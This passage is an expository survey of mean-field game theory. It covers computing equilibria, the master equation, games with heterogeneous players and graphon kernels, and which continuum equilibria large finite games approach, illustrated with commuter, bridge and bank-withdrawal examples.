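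Take the bus worth s and the old road worth 0.4 to everyone, and suppose each commuter takes the bus with probability s. The exploitability is

- s(0.4 − s) for s ≤ 0.4,
- (1 − s)(s − 0.4) for s ≥ 0.4.

It is zero at all three equilibria, 0, 0.4 and 1, including the middle one, which a search for maxima of the potential would miss. But it is not convex, and between the equilibria it rises to 0.04 at s = 0.2 and 0.09 at s = 0.7. The equilibrium reached by a method that always moves downhill therefore depends on where it starts. In more complicated games, such a method may stop at a local minimum that is not an equilibrium.

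Guo and Laurière turn this idea into an explicit optimisation problem for games with finitely many states, actions and periods. The variables are the share of players in each state who take each action in each period, a value for each state and period, and a *slack* for each state, action and period. The slack is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. They minimise the sum of three terms:

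- the squared error in the flow of players from one period to the next,
- the squared error in the Bellman equations, which link values and slacks to rewards,
- the total, over all states, actions and periods, of the share of players times the slack.

They prove that the sum is zero exactly at the equilibria, without assuming uniqueness, contraction or monotonicity. With the population that a given strategy produces and the correct values and slacks, the first two terms are zero and the third is the strategy's exploitability.

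The constraints are convex, but the objective generally is not, because rewards and transitions depend on the population. Guo and Laurière therefore prove only local convergence. They assume that rewards and transitions are twice continuously differentiable and belong to a broad class that includes polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. Under these assumptions, each equilibrium has a neighbourhood from which gradient descent with a small enough fixed step drives exploitability to zero. If no other equilibrium population is nearby, the method converges to that equilibrium's population. Different starting points can lead to different equilibria, and the theorem does not provide a way to choose a suitable starting point in advance.

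If rewards are linear in the population distribution and transitions do not depend on it, we can in principle find all equilibria by enumeration. For each state, action and period, either the share of players or the slack must be zero. Once we fix which one is zero each time, the remaining conditions are linear. But even with two states, two actions and four periods, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases to check.

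### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such problems with a class called *PPAD*. Its defining problem concerns a network of one-way links that is too large to write out, but a quick rule gives the neighbours of any point. Each point has at most one link in and one link out, and we know one point with a link out but none in. The path from this point must end somewhere, and the task is to find its other end or either end of another path. We can follow the path, but it may be exponentially long. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it is in PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it. Researchers conjecture that no algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time, which means time bounded by a power of the input size.

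Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. One might hope that a continuum of players makes the problem easier, but Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, show that in general it does not. They prove that three problems about mean-field games are PPAD-complete:

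- finding an approximately stationary distribution for a fixed strategy, when transitions depend on the population,
- finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with two periods, even if transitions do not depend on the population,
- the same two-period problem with rewards that are linear in the population distribution.

The proof for linear rewards starts from a two-player game and replaces each player with half the population. In the first period, each person moves to a state that represents one of their player's actions. In the second, they receive that action's average payoff against the other half. An equilibrium of the large game gives a Nash equilibrium of the original one. Schmeidler used a similar construction to derive Nash's existence theorem from his own.

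In the first two results, even a fixed level of accuracy is hard to reach. In the third, the required accuracy is part of the input, so a fast algorithm may still exist for rough answers.

These results concern the worst case as the number of states and actions grows, and extra structure can make the problem much easier. Yardim and colleagues list efficient methods for games with concave potentials and for some games whose smoothed best-response map is a contraction. For games with monotone rewards and transitions that do not depend on the population, continuous-time versions of fictitious play and related methods make exploitability shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the running time.

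The hardness of computing an equilibrium also affects whether we should expect players to reach one. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) considers the common defence that players will eventually reach an equilibrium by learning. It describes a simple process that leads to a Nash equilibrium, but computing one step of the process is as hard as computing the equilibrium.

### The master equation

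The pair of differential equations for continuous-time games describes equilibrium from one initial distribution, so we have to solve it again if the population starts from another. The *master equation*, which Lions introduced in lectures at the Collège de France, covers all initial distributions. Its unknown is U(t, x, m), the equilibrium cost from time t onwards for a player at x when the population distribution is m.

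We can see how this works in a game where only the average position m̄ matters. Players choose a velocity α, which costs ½α² per unit of time. At time T, a player at X_T receives a reward of h(m̄_T)·X_T. Whatever average a player expects, the best velocity is constant and equal to h(m̄_T). Let P(t, m̄) be the velocity that everybody chooses at time t if the average is then m̄. Over a short time dt the average moves by P dt, while the velocity stays the same. Hence

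∂P/∂t + P ∂P/∂m̄ = 0, with P(T, m̄) = h(m̄).

This one equation gives the equilibrium for every starting time and average. For example, if h(m̄) = −m̄, players want to be on the opposite side from the average, and the solution is P = −m̄/(1 + T − t). With one unit of time left and an average of 1, every player moves at velocity −½ and the average ends at ½.

Now let h(m̄) = tanh m̄, so that players want to be on the same side as the average. If the average is 0 with two units of time left, it can end at any solution of m̄ = 2 tanh m̄. The three solutions, 0 and about ±1.92, each give an equilibrium. P would need three values at the same point, so no function P can describe all three equilibria. The master equation therefore requires uniqueness. *The Global Well-posedness for Master Equations of Mean Field Games of Controls* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value function only if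 there is exactly one equilibrium from every starting time and distribution.

In general, the equilibrium cost along a path of distributions is u(t, x) = U(t, x, m_t). It changes over time both because less time remains and because the population moves. Substituting it into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives, for the game in the uniqueness proof,

−∂_t U − (σ²/2)ΔₓU + H(∇ₓU) − ∫ [ (σ²/2) div_y D_mU − D_mU · ∇H(∇ₓU(t, y, m)) ] dm(y) = f(x, m),

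with U(T, x, m) = g(x, m). Here D_mU(t, x, m, y) measures how the cost to a player at x changes when players at y move slightly. The integral adds up the effects of everybody's movement, both random and deliberate. Once we know U, a player's best velocity is −∇H(∇ₓU(t, x, m)), so we can follow the population forward from any initial distribution without solving a backward equation again. This also works with common noise. The equation then has extra terms, but U remains an ordinary function even though the population distribution is random.

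The difficulty is to show that a smooth U exists. In the example with m̄, a solution whose terminal slope is h′ has slope

h′/(1 − τh′)

at time τ before the end. If h is decreasing, the slope never becomes steeper than it was at the end. If h′ is positive, the slope becomes infinite at τ = 1/h′. Liu and colleagues use the same mechanism in general. They show that if the costs satisfy a monotonicity condition, U satisfies it at all earlier times. This limits how sharply U can respond to the population, so they can extend a solution backwards in short steps over any horizon.

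Their theorem covers games in which costs and dynamics depend on the joint distribution of positions and controls. It requires individual noise and either Lasry–Lions monotonicity or *displacement λ-monotonicity*, a weaker version of displacement monotonicity. They also assume that the fixed-point problem for players' current controls has a unique solution.

Jackson and Mészáros, who prove this instead of assuming it, treat games in which players choose their velocity directly. They also require individual noise, and assume that the costs have bounded derivatives of orders two to five and that the running cost is strongly convex in velocity. Under Lasry–Lions monotonicity and an additional bound on how steeply costs change with position, the master equation has exactly one classical solution for any horizon. The other theorem lets costs violate displacement monotonicity to some extent, provided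 that

C_a > T·C_g + (T²/2)·C_x.

C_a measures the convexity of the running cost in velocity, while C_g and C_x measure how far the terminal and running costs violate the condition. If both are zero, any horizon is allowed. In the example with h = tanh, the inequality becomes T < 1, which is exactly the horizon up to which U stays smooth. For the earlier quadratic game with q = 1 and c = 2, it becomes T < √2 ≈ 1.41, while uniqueness first fails at π/2 ≈ 1.57. (Neither example satisfies all the boundedness assumptions, but both show how close the inequality is to the true limit.)

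According to Jackson and Mészáros, uniqueness of the solution U follows from uniqueness of the equilibrium by a standard argument, but existence is harder to prove. They obtain U as a limit of the value functions of games with finitely many players.

Li, Liu and colleagues (*Master Equations for Mean Field Game of Controls*, 2026) expect that a change of variables would remove the limit on the horizon for displacement λ-monotone costs. They also treat costs that are only Lipschitz in the population distribution, for which a smooth U may not exist. They define a weak solution and prove that it exists and is unique under either monotonicity condition, even without individual noise. Under suitable assumptions, it coincides with four other notions of solution proposed earlier.

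Without monotonicity, existence results usually require a short horizon. *Local Well-posedness of General Mean Field Game Master Equations* (Mou, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) proves short-horizon existence for games with interaction through controls, games in which players control the size of their random shocks, and games with one major player. For potential games, however, Li and colleagues report that earlier work established well-posedness without monotonicity for a version of the master equation.

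## Players who differ in type and in whom they interact with

Most of the theorems above on games played over time assume that all players have the same payoffs and respond to the same population distribution. If players differ only in their own payoffs and dynamics, the theorems still hold with little change. If they also respond to different parts of the population, each player faces a different aggregate, and both existence and uniqueness need new conditions.

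### Types as part of the state

Suppose there are two kinds of firm, in equal numbers, and each firm has one machine. As before, a working machine breaks down each month with probability 0.1, and firms are less likely to repair a broken machine when a larger share m of all machines is working. Firms of the first kind repair with probability 0.9 − 0.8m. Firms of the second kind have higher costs and repair with probability 0.5 − 0.4m. In equilibrium, about 76 per cent of the first kind's machines and 68 per cent of the second kind's are working, so m is about 0.72.

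We can treat the pair (x, θ) as the state, where θ is a fixed type from a finite set. This already gave us existence, and Light and Weintraub show that their uniqueness theorem extends to this case too. We only need to check the theorem's two monotonicity conditions for each type separately, and we don't need to rank the types. Both kinds of firm in the example satisfy the conditions, so the equilibrium is unique.

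The original theorem requires the long-run distribution to be the same from any starting point, but a firm with high costs keeps them forever, so the long-run distribution of (x, θ) depends on the initial shares of the types. The proof still works if we instead fix these shares and require a single long-run distribution for each type.

Light and Weintraub let payoffs depend on other players' states but not on their types. Without this restriction, there can be more than one equilibrium. In the earlier example, brick and timber firms both satisfy the monotonicity conditions, but each kind responds only to the other kind's machines, and the game has three equilibria.

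### Traits that others respond to

In many games, payoffs depend on who takes which action. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers have cars and 20 per cent have lorries. Let c be the share of all drivers who take a car over the bridge, and l the share who take a lorry over it. The bridge is worth 1 − c − 4l to a car driver and 1 − c − l to a lorry driver, and the old road is worth 0.4 to everybody.

This game has two equilibria. In one, c = 0.6 and l = 0, and any driver would get 0.4 on the bridge. In the other, c = 0 and l = 0.2, and lorry drivers get 0.8 on the bridge, while a car driver would get 0.2 there. Every driver dislikes every additional vehicle, yet in equilibrium the bridge can carry either 60 or 20 per cent of the traffic. Milchtaich's uniqueness proof does not apply, because it requires a player's payoff from an action to depend only on the total share of players who take it.

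Traits, as defined in *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, represent the differences between players. Khan and colleagues relate games with traits to George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's work on identity, in which people care how members of different social categories behave.

With finitely many traits and actions, the existence proof for one-shot games still works. A conjecture is now a finite list of shares, one for each trait-action pair, and indifferent players with the same trait can split in any proportions. With uncountably many traits, the list is infinite, and a pure equilibrium may not exist even with only two actions, as in the game where each player chooses the opposite of what most younger players choose.

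The nowhere equivalence condition restores the existence of pure equilibria. *On pure-strategy Nash equilibria in large games* (Wu, 2022) introduces another condition, called coarser traits, and shows that it is necessary for pure equilibria to exist in large games with traits. Coarser traits is also necessary and sufficient for a property that links these games to large finite ones.

### Unequal weights

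A trait can also be the player's own name, as in Otsuka's theorem. A common special case labels the players with the numbers from 0 to 1 and lets each player give different weights to different others. A *graphon* is a measurable function w(a, b) that specifies the weight player a gives to player b. If x(b) is the average state of players with label b, player a responds to

z(a) = ∫ w(a, b) x(b) db.

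If w is 1 everywhere, every player responds to the population average. Otherwise z(a) generally differs from player to player. Graphons that arise as limits of large networks with many links are symmetric, meaning that w(a, b) = w(b, a). A weight function that need not be symmetric is usually called a *kernel*.

*Heterogeneous Mean Field Games and Local Well-posedness* (Qiao, 2025) gives banks as an example. Standard mean-field models of financial crises assume that each bank affects all others equally, but in practice banks lend much more to some banks than to others.

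The game in which players go against the majority of younger players has the kernel w(a, b) = 1 for b < a and 0 otherwise. With actions +1 and −1, player a prefers the action whose sign is opposite to that of z(a). Kernel games can therefore lack a pure equilibrium, in this example because indifferent players have to split between the two actions. The dynamic theorems below avoid this problem by making assumptions under which each player's optimal movement is unique.

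### A family of laws

The *law* of a player's state is its probability distribution. In a graphon game, a conjecture must specify a law μ^a for each label a, or a path of laws for each label if the game is played over time. The laws must depend measurably on the label, because otherwise we could not average over players.

Such a family contains the same information as a joint distribution of labels and states whose marginal distribution of labels is fixed. Daniel Lacker and Agathe Soret use this to treat a graphon game as an ordinary mean-field game in which the label is an additional component of the state. We used the same method for finitely many types, but now there is a continuum of types and players respond to them.

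Qiao compares three ways of combining the rest of the population into something player a responds to. Suppose player a gives everyone a weight of ½, half the population is at position 0, and the other half is at position 2.

- Aggregating states means taking the weighted integral of the positions, which is 0.5. It would be the same if everybody were at position 1.
- Aggregating laws gives the measure ∫ w(a, b) μ^b db. This puts mass ¼ on each position, so it also records that the population is divided.
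- Normalising the aggregated laws means dividing by player a's total weight, which gives mass ½ on each position. A player with strong links to others then faces the same aggregate as one with weak links.

All three aggregates depend only on the family of laws, so Qiao covers all three versions by letting payoffs and dynamics depend directly on that family.

### One noise or a continuum of noises

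If each label has its own independent Brownian motion, aggregating states raises the same measurability problem as independent coin tosses. Qiao solves it with a Fubini extension, which allows each realised state in the integral to be replaced with its expected value.

If players respond only to laws, their noises need not be independent. Wang and Xia (2026), in *Kernel-Based Heterogeneous Mean Field Games on a Continuum Type Space*, use the same Brownian motion W for all types. This leaves the family of laws, and hence the equilibrium conditions, the same as with independent noises. For example, if nobody moves deliberately and everyone starts at 0, the law at time t is normal with variance proportional to t, whether or not players share a noise.

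We can use one noise for every label if we think of each label as a large group of players with independent noises, and of X^a as the state of a representative member. If the labels were individual players who shared one noise, their realised average would fluctuate. We still have to check that the law of X^a depends measurably on the label a. Wang and Xia construct each player's solution by repeated approximation, starting from measurable functions of label, time and outcome. Each approximation is again measurable, and so is the limit.

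### Existence and uniqueness over short horizons

Qiao measures the distance between two families by

d(μ, ν) = ∫ W(μ^a, ν^a) da,

where W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we have to move probability mass to turn one law into the other. Families of laws form a complete metric space under d, so we can use Banach's theorem. (Qiao's proof infers convergence at almost every label from convergence on average. This is valid only for a subsequence, but a subsequence is enough.)

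The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Drift, volatility and payoffs are Lipschitz in the player's own state and in the family of laws.
- Volatility never comes close to zero, and players cannot control it.
- The Hamiltonian and its derivative with respect to the marginal value p are Lipschitz in the state and in p. This excludes quadratic movement costs with unlimited speed, whose Hamiltonian is ½p², but allows them if speed is bounded.
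- An optimal strategy exists that depends measurably on the label.

For any conjectured family of laws, each player solves a control problem, and the resulting laws form a new family. A different conjecture can change terminal payoffs by an amount that does not shrink with the horizon T. But players have only time T to respond, so the distance between the new families is at most a constant times √T times the distance between the conjectures. For small enough T, the map from conjectures to new families is therefore a contraction, and the game has exactly one equilibrium family.

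The theorem holds even if the graphon is asymmetric, and whether players follow or avoid one another, but only over short horizons. We cannot expect uniqueness over every horizon without further assumptions, because a constant graphon gives an ordinary mean-field game, and some of those have several equilibria over long horizons.

### Existence with a weak kernel

Wang and Xia allow longer horizons if the kernel is weak enough. Players of type a respond to

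z_t(a) = ∫ w(a, b) E[X_t^b] db,

where w is square-integrable and need not be symmetric. The dynamics may be nonlinear. Each player must have a unique best control at every moment, and payoffs must be strongly concave in the player's own state. Together with a further monotonicity condition, this ensures that each player's forward–backward equations have exactly one solution for any given path of z.

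Schauder's theorem requires compactness, which families of laws generally lack. The binary digits from the discussion of common noise again provide an example. If players with label b are at +1 or −1 depending on the n-th digit of b, no subsequence of these families converges. But the aggregates z(a) converge to 0 for almost every a, because as n grows, the positions alternate over ever shorter intervals of labels and cancel out in the integral. Wang and Xia therefore look for a fixed point among paths of z and recover the family of laws afterwards.

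They also need a set of paths that the best-response map takes into itself. Let κ be the *operator norm* of the kernel, the smallest number such that the root mean square of z over all labels is never more than κ times that of the average states. If the mean square of z is at most R at all times, then the mean square of the aggregate that results from optimal play is at most

κ²(C₁ + C₂(1 + T)R),

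where C₁ and C₂ come from the players' control problems. If C₂(1 + T)κ² < 1, this is at most R for large enough R, so an equilibrium exists.

This condition limits the size of players' responses but not how sharply they change with the conjecture, so it does not make the map a contraction or guarantee uniqueness. The permitted strength of the kernel also depends on the horizon T, both directly and through C₂.

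### Uniqueness with two types of investor

For uniqueness, Wang and Xia compare two equilibrium families, as in the proof based on displacement monotonicity. They work out the condition for investors who differ in how much they dislike risk. In a one-dimensional version, an investor of type a has a position X_t that follows

dX_t = (u_t + c·z_t(a)) dt + σ dW_t,

and chooses u to maximise the expected value of

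∫₀ᵀ ( s·z_t(a)·X_t − ½γ(a)X_t² − ½u_t² ) dt − ½gγ(a)X_T².

Here γ(a) is the investor's risk aversion, and g is positive. If s is positive, investors want to imitate those to whom they give positive weight, and if it is negative, they want to do the opposite. The number c measures how strongly others move an investor's position directly. There is at most one equilibrium if

γ_min > |s|κ + c²κ²/4,

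where γ_min is the lowest risk aversion in the population.

To prove this, let ΔX, Δp and Δz be the differences between two supposed equilibria in an investor's position, its marginal value and the aggregate. Averaging over types and noise gives

d/dt E[ΔX·Δp] = E[(Δp)² + γ(ΔX)² + c·Δz·Δp − s·Δz·ΔX].

The root mean square of Δz is at most κ times that of ΔX. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and completing the square, the right-hand side is therefore at least (γ_min − |s|κ − c²κ²/4)·E[(ΔX)²]. Under the condition, E[ΔX·Δp] cannot fall over time. It starts at zero and equals −g·E[γ(ΔX)²] ≤ 0 at time T, so ΔX is zero throughout.

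Now suppose that half the investors are bold, with γ = 1, and half are cautious, with γ = 3. Everyone gives weight 0.4 to investors of their own type and 1.2 to those of the other type. If the average positions of the two types are x₁ and x₂, the aggregates are

z₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂.

If both averages are 1, both aggregates are 0.8. If the averages are 1 and −1, the aggregates are −0.4 and 0.4. No other combination gives a ratio above 0.8, so κ = 0.8. For s = c = 1, the condition is 1 > 0.8 + 0.16, so there is at most one equilibrium. For s = 1.1 and c = 1, the condition fails.

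The root mean square of the weights is an upper bound on κ and is easier to compute than κ itself. Here it is about 0.89, which is too large to establish uniqueness even for s = c = 1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With c = 0, it requires |s| < 1.25. But in that case the average positions satisfy

x₁″ = x₁ − s·z₁ and x₂″ = 3x₂ − s·z₂,

and a direct calculation shows that the equilibrium is unique over every horizon for s between 0 and about 2.06. The general condition is stricter because it treats all investors as though they were bold. If they really were all bold, 1.25 would be the exact limit for positive s.

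In this example, uniqueness implies existence, with no separate restriction on the kernel. The averages and their marginal values solve four linear equations with four boundary conditions, and such a system has a solution if it can't have more than one.

Negative values of s show that uniqueness depends on the kernel. In ordinary mean-field games with quadratic costs, the equilibrium was unique when players wanted to avoid the average. Suppose all investors here have γ = 1, c = 0 and s below −2.5, so they strongly want to be on the opposite side from others. Each type mostly responds to the other, so if one type moves right, the other moves left, which pushes the first further right. For some horizons there are then infinitely many equilibria when both averages start at 0. The Lasry–Lions condition fails because, when the two types have opposite averages, the kernel gives each type an aggregate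 with the opposite sign to its own average, as with the factor −0.4 above. For players who avoid others, the condition requires a symmetric kernel to have no negative eigenvalues.

### The loss of symmetry

Each label has its own pair of equations, whereas an ordinary mean-field game needs only one pair, for a representative player. The family of laws links all these pairs, but we can sometimes separate them. For example, if both types of investor have the same risk aversion, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ satisfy separate equations, which we can solve one at a time.

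This simplification fails when preferences differ. If both types start with the same positive average but have γ = 1 and γ = 3, the cautious investors reduce their positions faster, so a gap opens between the types and then affects both. Wang and Xia find the same effect in a continuum of types. Their kernel transmits only three patterns: a movement common to all investors, a contrast between cautious and bold investors, and a contrast between those in the middle and those at the extremes. These patterns evolve separately if all investors are equally risk averse, but otherwise they affect one another and can also interact with infinitely many patterns that the kernel does not transmit. We can approximate the game by keeping finitely many patterns, but Wang and Xia do not bound the error.

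The master equation also becomes harder. Qiao derives one equation for each label, and the unknown in each equation depends on time, the player's state and the entire family of laws. Qiao leaves for future work the question of when these equations have solutions.

Graphons also describe only dense networks. If each player has five contacts however large the population is, the share of possible links that exist tends to zero as the population grows, and the limiting graphon is zero everywhere. Players would then appear not to interact, although each still interacts with five others. Qiao notes that researchers have studied such games using other notions of a limiting network or the special structure of particular networks.

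## Games with several equilibria, and which of them finite games approach

Real populations are finite, so when a continuum game has several equilibria, we can ask which of them resemble equilibria of large finite games. The *approximation* claim is that players in a large finite game lose little by following a mean-field equilibrium. The separate *convergence* claim is that exact equilibria of finite games approach mean-field equilibria as the number of players N grows.

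The bus line shows why the difference between approximate and exact equilibria matters. Suppose the bus is worth s to every commuter, where s is the share who take it, and the old road is worth 0.4. The continuum game then has equilibria at s = 0, 0.4 and 1. Now suppose there are 100 commuters and 40 take the bus. A driver who switches raises the share to 0.41 and gains only 0.01, so this is an approximate equilibrium. But the only exact pure equilibria are an empty bus and a full one, because passengers stay only if the share is at least 0.4 and drivers keep driving only if it is at most 0.39. Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2019), in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, warn that approximate and exact equilibria can look quite different for this reason.

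If commuters may randomise, there is also an exact equilibrium in which each takes the bus with probability (0.4N − 1)/(N − 1), which tends to 0.4 as N grows. Which equilibria finite games approach therefore depends on the strategies we allow as well as on the payoffs.

### Why mean-field strategies are nearly optimal

Suppose N players independently use the same mean-field strategy in a one-shot game with two actions. Suppose also that any payoff changes by at most Ld when the population share changes by d.

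- The players' independent choices make the realised share fluctuate around its mean-field value with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√N).
- A single player's own choice changes the share by at most 1/N.
- The expected payoff from either action is therefore within L/(2√N) + L/N of its mean-field value.
- The strategy is optimal at the mean-field values, so no player can gain more than L/√N + 2L/N by deviating.

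The gain from deviating in a game with N players is sometimes exactly of order 1/√N. Suppose the old road is worth 0.4 and the bridge is worth 0.4 − |s − 0.6|, where s is the share of drivers on the bridge, and every driver takes the bridge with probability 0.6. Random fluctuations in s in either direction make the bridge worse, so a driver gains about 0.39/√N by avoiding it, or 0.004 with 10,000 drivers. If the bridge is worth 1 − s instead, upward and downward fluctuations cancel on average and the gain is only 0.4/N.

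When players have different sizes, the weight of the largest player bounds the error. *A Unifying Closed Graph Property for Equilibria in Large Games* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2020) uses the fact that the variance of the realised share is at most that weight.

The proof extends to games over time because a mean-field strategy depends only on the time and the player's own state. If one player deviates, the others keep the same strategies. Their states change only if their dynamics depend on the population, and then only by order 1/N. The error is again of order 1/√N when payoffs depend smoothly on averages, but it can shrink more slowly when payoffs depend on a whole distribution in many dimensions.

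Continuity is essential. Possamaï and Tangpi cite a counterexample by Luciano Campi and Markus Fischer, a game with degenerate noise in which players can be absorbed at a boundary.

### From finite equilibria to the continuum

For one-shot games, Chen, Wu and Xu prove convergence under weak assumptions: payoffs are continuous, the distributions of characteristics converge weakly, and the size of the largest player tends to zero. If the average mixed strategies in equilibria of the finite games also converge, their limit comes from a randomised equilibrium of the continuum game. The proof uses the same estimates as above, in the other direction. Each finite player's strategy is nearly optimal against the average mixed strategy, and by continuity the error vanishes in the limit. To get a pure equilibrium, we also need a rich enough player space, as the street game showed.

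In games played over time, we have to specify what players observe. In an *open-loop* equilibrium, players commit to plans that depend on the random shocks but don't change if somebody deviates. In a *closed-loop* equilibrium, players observe one another's states and can react. This makes a single player's influence harder to bound, because one deviation might change everybody's behaviour.

*Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) gives an example of finite-game equilibria whose limit is not an equilibrium of the continuum game. People leave a population at rate 1 and are replaced by newcomers, who choose once and for all on arrival whether to contribute to a public good. Everyone receives the share x of contributors, and contributors also pay c, so in a continuum nobody would contribute. In the finite game, suppose newcomers contribute only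 if they see everyone else contributing. A single free rider then stops all later contributions, and x decays as e^(−t). With a discount rate of r, the free rider's average payoff is (1 + r)/(2 + r), compared with 1 − c for contributing. Universal contribution is therefore an equilibrium for every large population size N if c < 1/(2 + r).

Imperfect observation removes this problem. Iijima and Oyama assume that newcomers see only a noisy signal, whose distribution changes at most in proportion to changes in x. One person's choice then changes each later newcomer's behaviour by order 1/N. In large populations, every equilibrium action is nearly optimal for a player who ignores their own influence, and the same error bound holds for all equilibria.

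The master equation gives another way to control reactions. Possamaï and Tangpi recount that Pierre Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions used it to make the first breakthrough for closed-loop equilibria. If the equation has a smooth solution U, we can substitute each player's state and the distribution of the other players into U. The result satisfies the finite game's equations up to a small error, because one player's movement changes the distribution by only 1/N. This proves convergence over any horizon but, as we saw, a smooth U requires a unique equilibrium.

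Augeraud, Ghilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policies for Environmental Assets under Spatial Heterogeneity and Global Awareness*, find explicit equilibria of both kinds for local authorities that manage natural resources. The two differ by terms of order 1/N and converge to the same unique mean-field equilibrium.

Lacker proved that, even in games with several equilibria, limits of finite games' closed-loop equilibria are weak mean-field equilibria, provided individual noise does not vanish. Weak equilibria can be random mixtures of ordinary equilibria, so the result does not determine which equilibria finite games approach.

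### Finite equilibria with no mean-field limit

Graber (2025), in *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium*, gives an example with discontinuous payoffs. In a simple case, an even number of players have one unit of time to move along a line, and moving at speed v costs ½v² per unit of time. At the end, a player at x incurs an additional cost of x if the other players' average position is negative, and none otherwise. A player who expects a negative average should therefore move left by 1, and a player who expects any other average should stay still.

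Suppose half the players start at 2 and half at −1. The continuum game has an equilibrium in which everyone stays and another in which everyone moves left. The finite game also has an equilibrium in which only the players at 2 move, so that half end at 1 and half at −1. The final positions then sum to zero, so the other players' average position is negative for a player at 1, who was right to move, and positive for a player at −1, who was right to stay.

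This is an equilibrium for every even N, but its limit is not. In the continuum, the average is exactly zero for everyone, so the players who moved should have stayed. If the terminal cost were continuous in the average, the two groups would face nearly the same cost in a large population and could not keep acting on different expectations. Graber proposes discarding finite equilibria that do not converge to a mean-field equilibrium.

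### A crowd that can change direction

In Hajek and Livesay's two-state game, players want to be with the majority, and half start in each state. Beyond the critical horizon T_c, the number of equilibria keeps growing. With random switching at rate ρ < ½, it is

1 + 2⌈(T − T_c)√(1 − 4ρ²)/π⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Without random switching, there are three equilibria for horizons between 1.57 and 4.71. In two of them, the population gradually gathers in one state. Beyond 4.71 there are two more, in which it leans first towards one state and then towards the other. Players who expect the reversal start to switch in advance and so bring it about.

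The finite game has only one equilibrium in which players respond to current states. Hajek and Livesay prove that if ρ > 0 and the population paths under this equilibrium converge to a deterministic path, that path is a mean-field equilibrium. They conjecture that these limits are the stable fixed points of the best-response map, meaning those that repeatedly applying the map leads back to after a small disturbance.

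Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, identify the limit in a similar game. The states are −1 and 1. Players pay ½a² per unit of time to switch at rate a, and at the end a player in state x pays −Mx, where M is the population's average state. Everyone therefore wants to finish with the majority. If the average starts at m₀ and the horizon is T = 2, the equilibrium condition is

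4M³ − 3M = m₀.

Suppose 75 per cent of players start in state 1, so that m₀ = ½. In the three equilibria, about 97, 41 and 12 per cent of players end in state 1. In the last two, players leave the majority state because they expect enough others to do the same.

The finite game again has a unique closed-loop equilibrium. Cecchin and colleagues work backwards from the end to prove that players in the majority never switch, so the majority can only grow. As N increases, the finite equilibria converge to the mean-field equilibrium that ends with 97 per cent in state 1. The error is of order 1/N for expected costs and 1/√N for individual players' paths. The constants in these bounds grow without limit as the starting point approaches an even split.

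Conversely, Cecchin and colleagues mention games with finitely many actions in which the mean-field equilibrium is unique but the finite game has several closed-loop equilibria, not all of which converge to it.

### Withdrawing from a bank

In the game of Nutz and colleagues, depositors decide when to withdraw their money. Each depositor receives a private warning signal Y, which never falls over time. A depositor withdraws once

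Y + cu ≥ r,

where u is the share of others who have withdrawn, c measures how alarming their withdrawals are, and r is the interest rate. If F is the distribution function of signals at a given time, a share 1 − F(r − cu) wants to have withdrawn by then. The equilibrium condition is therefore

u + F(r − cu) = 1.

This equation can have several solutions. An equilibrium path is a choice of one solution at each time such that u never decreases over time. Nutz and colleagues classify solutions by how the left-hand side meets 1 as u increases. It crosses 1 from below at an *increasing-transversal* solution, crosses from above at a *decreasing-transversal* one, and touches 1 without crossing at a *tangential* one.

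The slope of the left-hand side is 1 − cF′(r − cu). If a further 1 per cent of depositors withdraw, about cF′ per cent want to follow. At an increasing-transversal solution cF′ is less than 1, so the disturbance dies out, while at a decreasing-transversal solution it grows. Nutz and colleagues prove that increasing-transversal solutions are limits of finite equilibria and that strongly decreasing-transversal ones are not. Tangential solutions may or may not be limits.

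For example, let r = c = 1 and F(y) = 3y² − 2y³ for signals between 0 and 1. The condition becomes u = F(u), as for the bus with varied commuters, and its solutions are 0, ½ and 1. At ½, if a further 1 per cent of players withdraw, another 1.5 per cent follow, so this solution is decreasing-transversal.

To see why the solutions differ in finite games, let S_k be the number of depositors who would withdraw if k − 1 others had done so, minus k. An equilibrium with k withdrawals requires S_k = 0. It also requires S_{k+1} = −1, because no other depositor must want to withdraw after those k. When k rises by one, S_k falls by one unless more depositors join, and it can rise by several if many join at once.

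Near an increasing-transversal solution, S goes from positive to negative. It can fall only one step at a time, so it must step from 0 to −1, which gives an equilibrium. Near a decreasing-transversal solution, S goes from negative to positive and steps from 0 to −1 only if it dips on the way. In the example, a large population has such a dip near u = ½ with probability at most about 42 per cent. Without the dip, the finite game has no equilibrium nearby. Decreasing-transversal solutions can therefore appear in the limit only as one outcome of a random mixture, and Nutz and colleagues bound their probability by a function of the slope.

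A small change to F can eliminate a tangential solution. The signals in a finite population vary randomly around F, so the lowest finite equilibrium may sometimes be close to a tangential solution and sometimes to the next solution up. The limit of this equilibrium can then be a random mixture of the two.

### Selection by vanishing noise

If the population starts exactly at a tipping point, small shocks determine which way it moves. In *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018) study players on a line who want to finish on the same side of 0 as the average player. All start at 0, and there are three equilibria, in which the average stays at 0, moves right or moves left.

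If a common shock also moves all players, the equilibrium is unique. As this common noise vanishes, the equilibrium converges to a random choice between moving right and moving left, each with probability 1/2. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom prove that the open-loop equilibria of the finite game, with individual noise only, have the same limit. The players' private shocks do not cancel exactly, so they move the average by an amount of order 1/√N, as a small common shock would. Once the average is slightly to the right, players expect it to continue in that direction. If the average starts away from zero, both limits should select only the equilibrium that stays on the same side.

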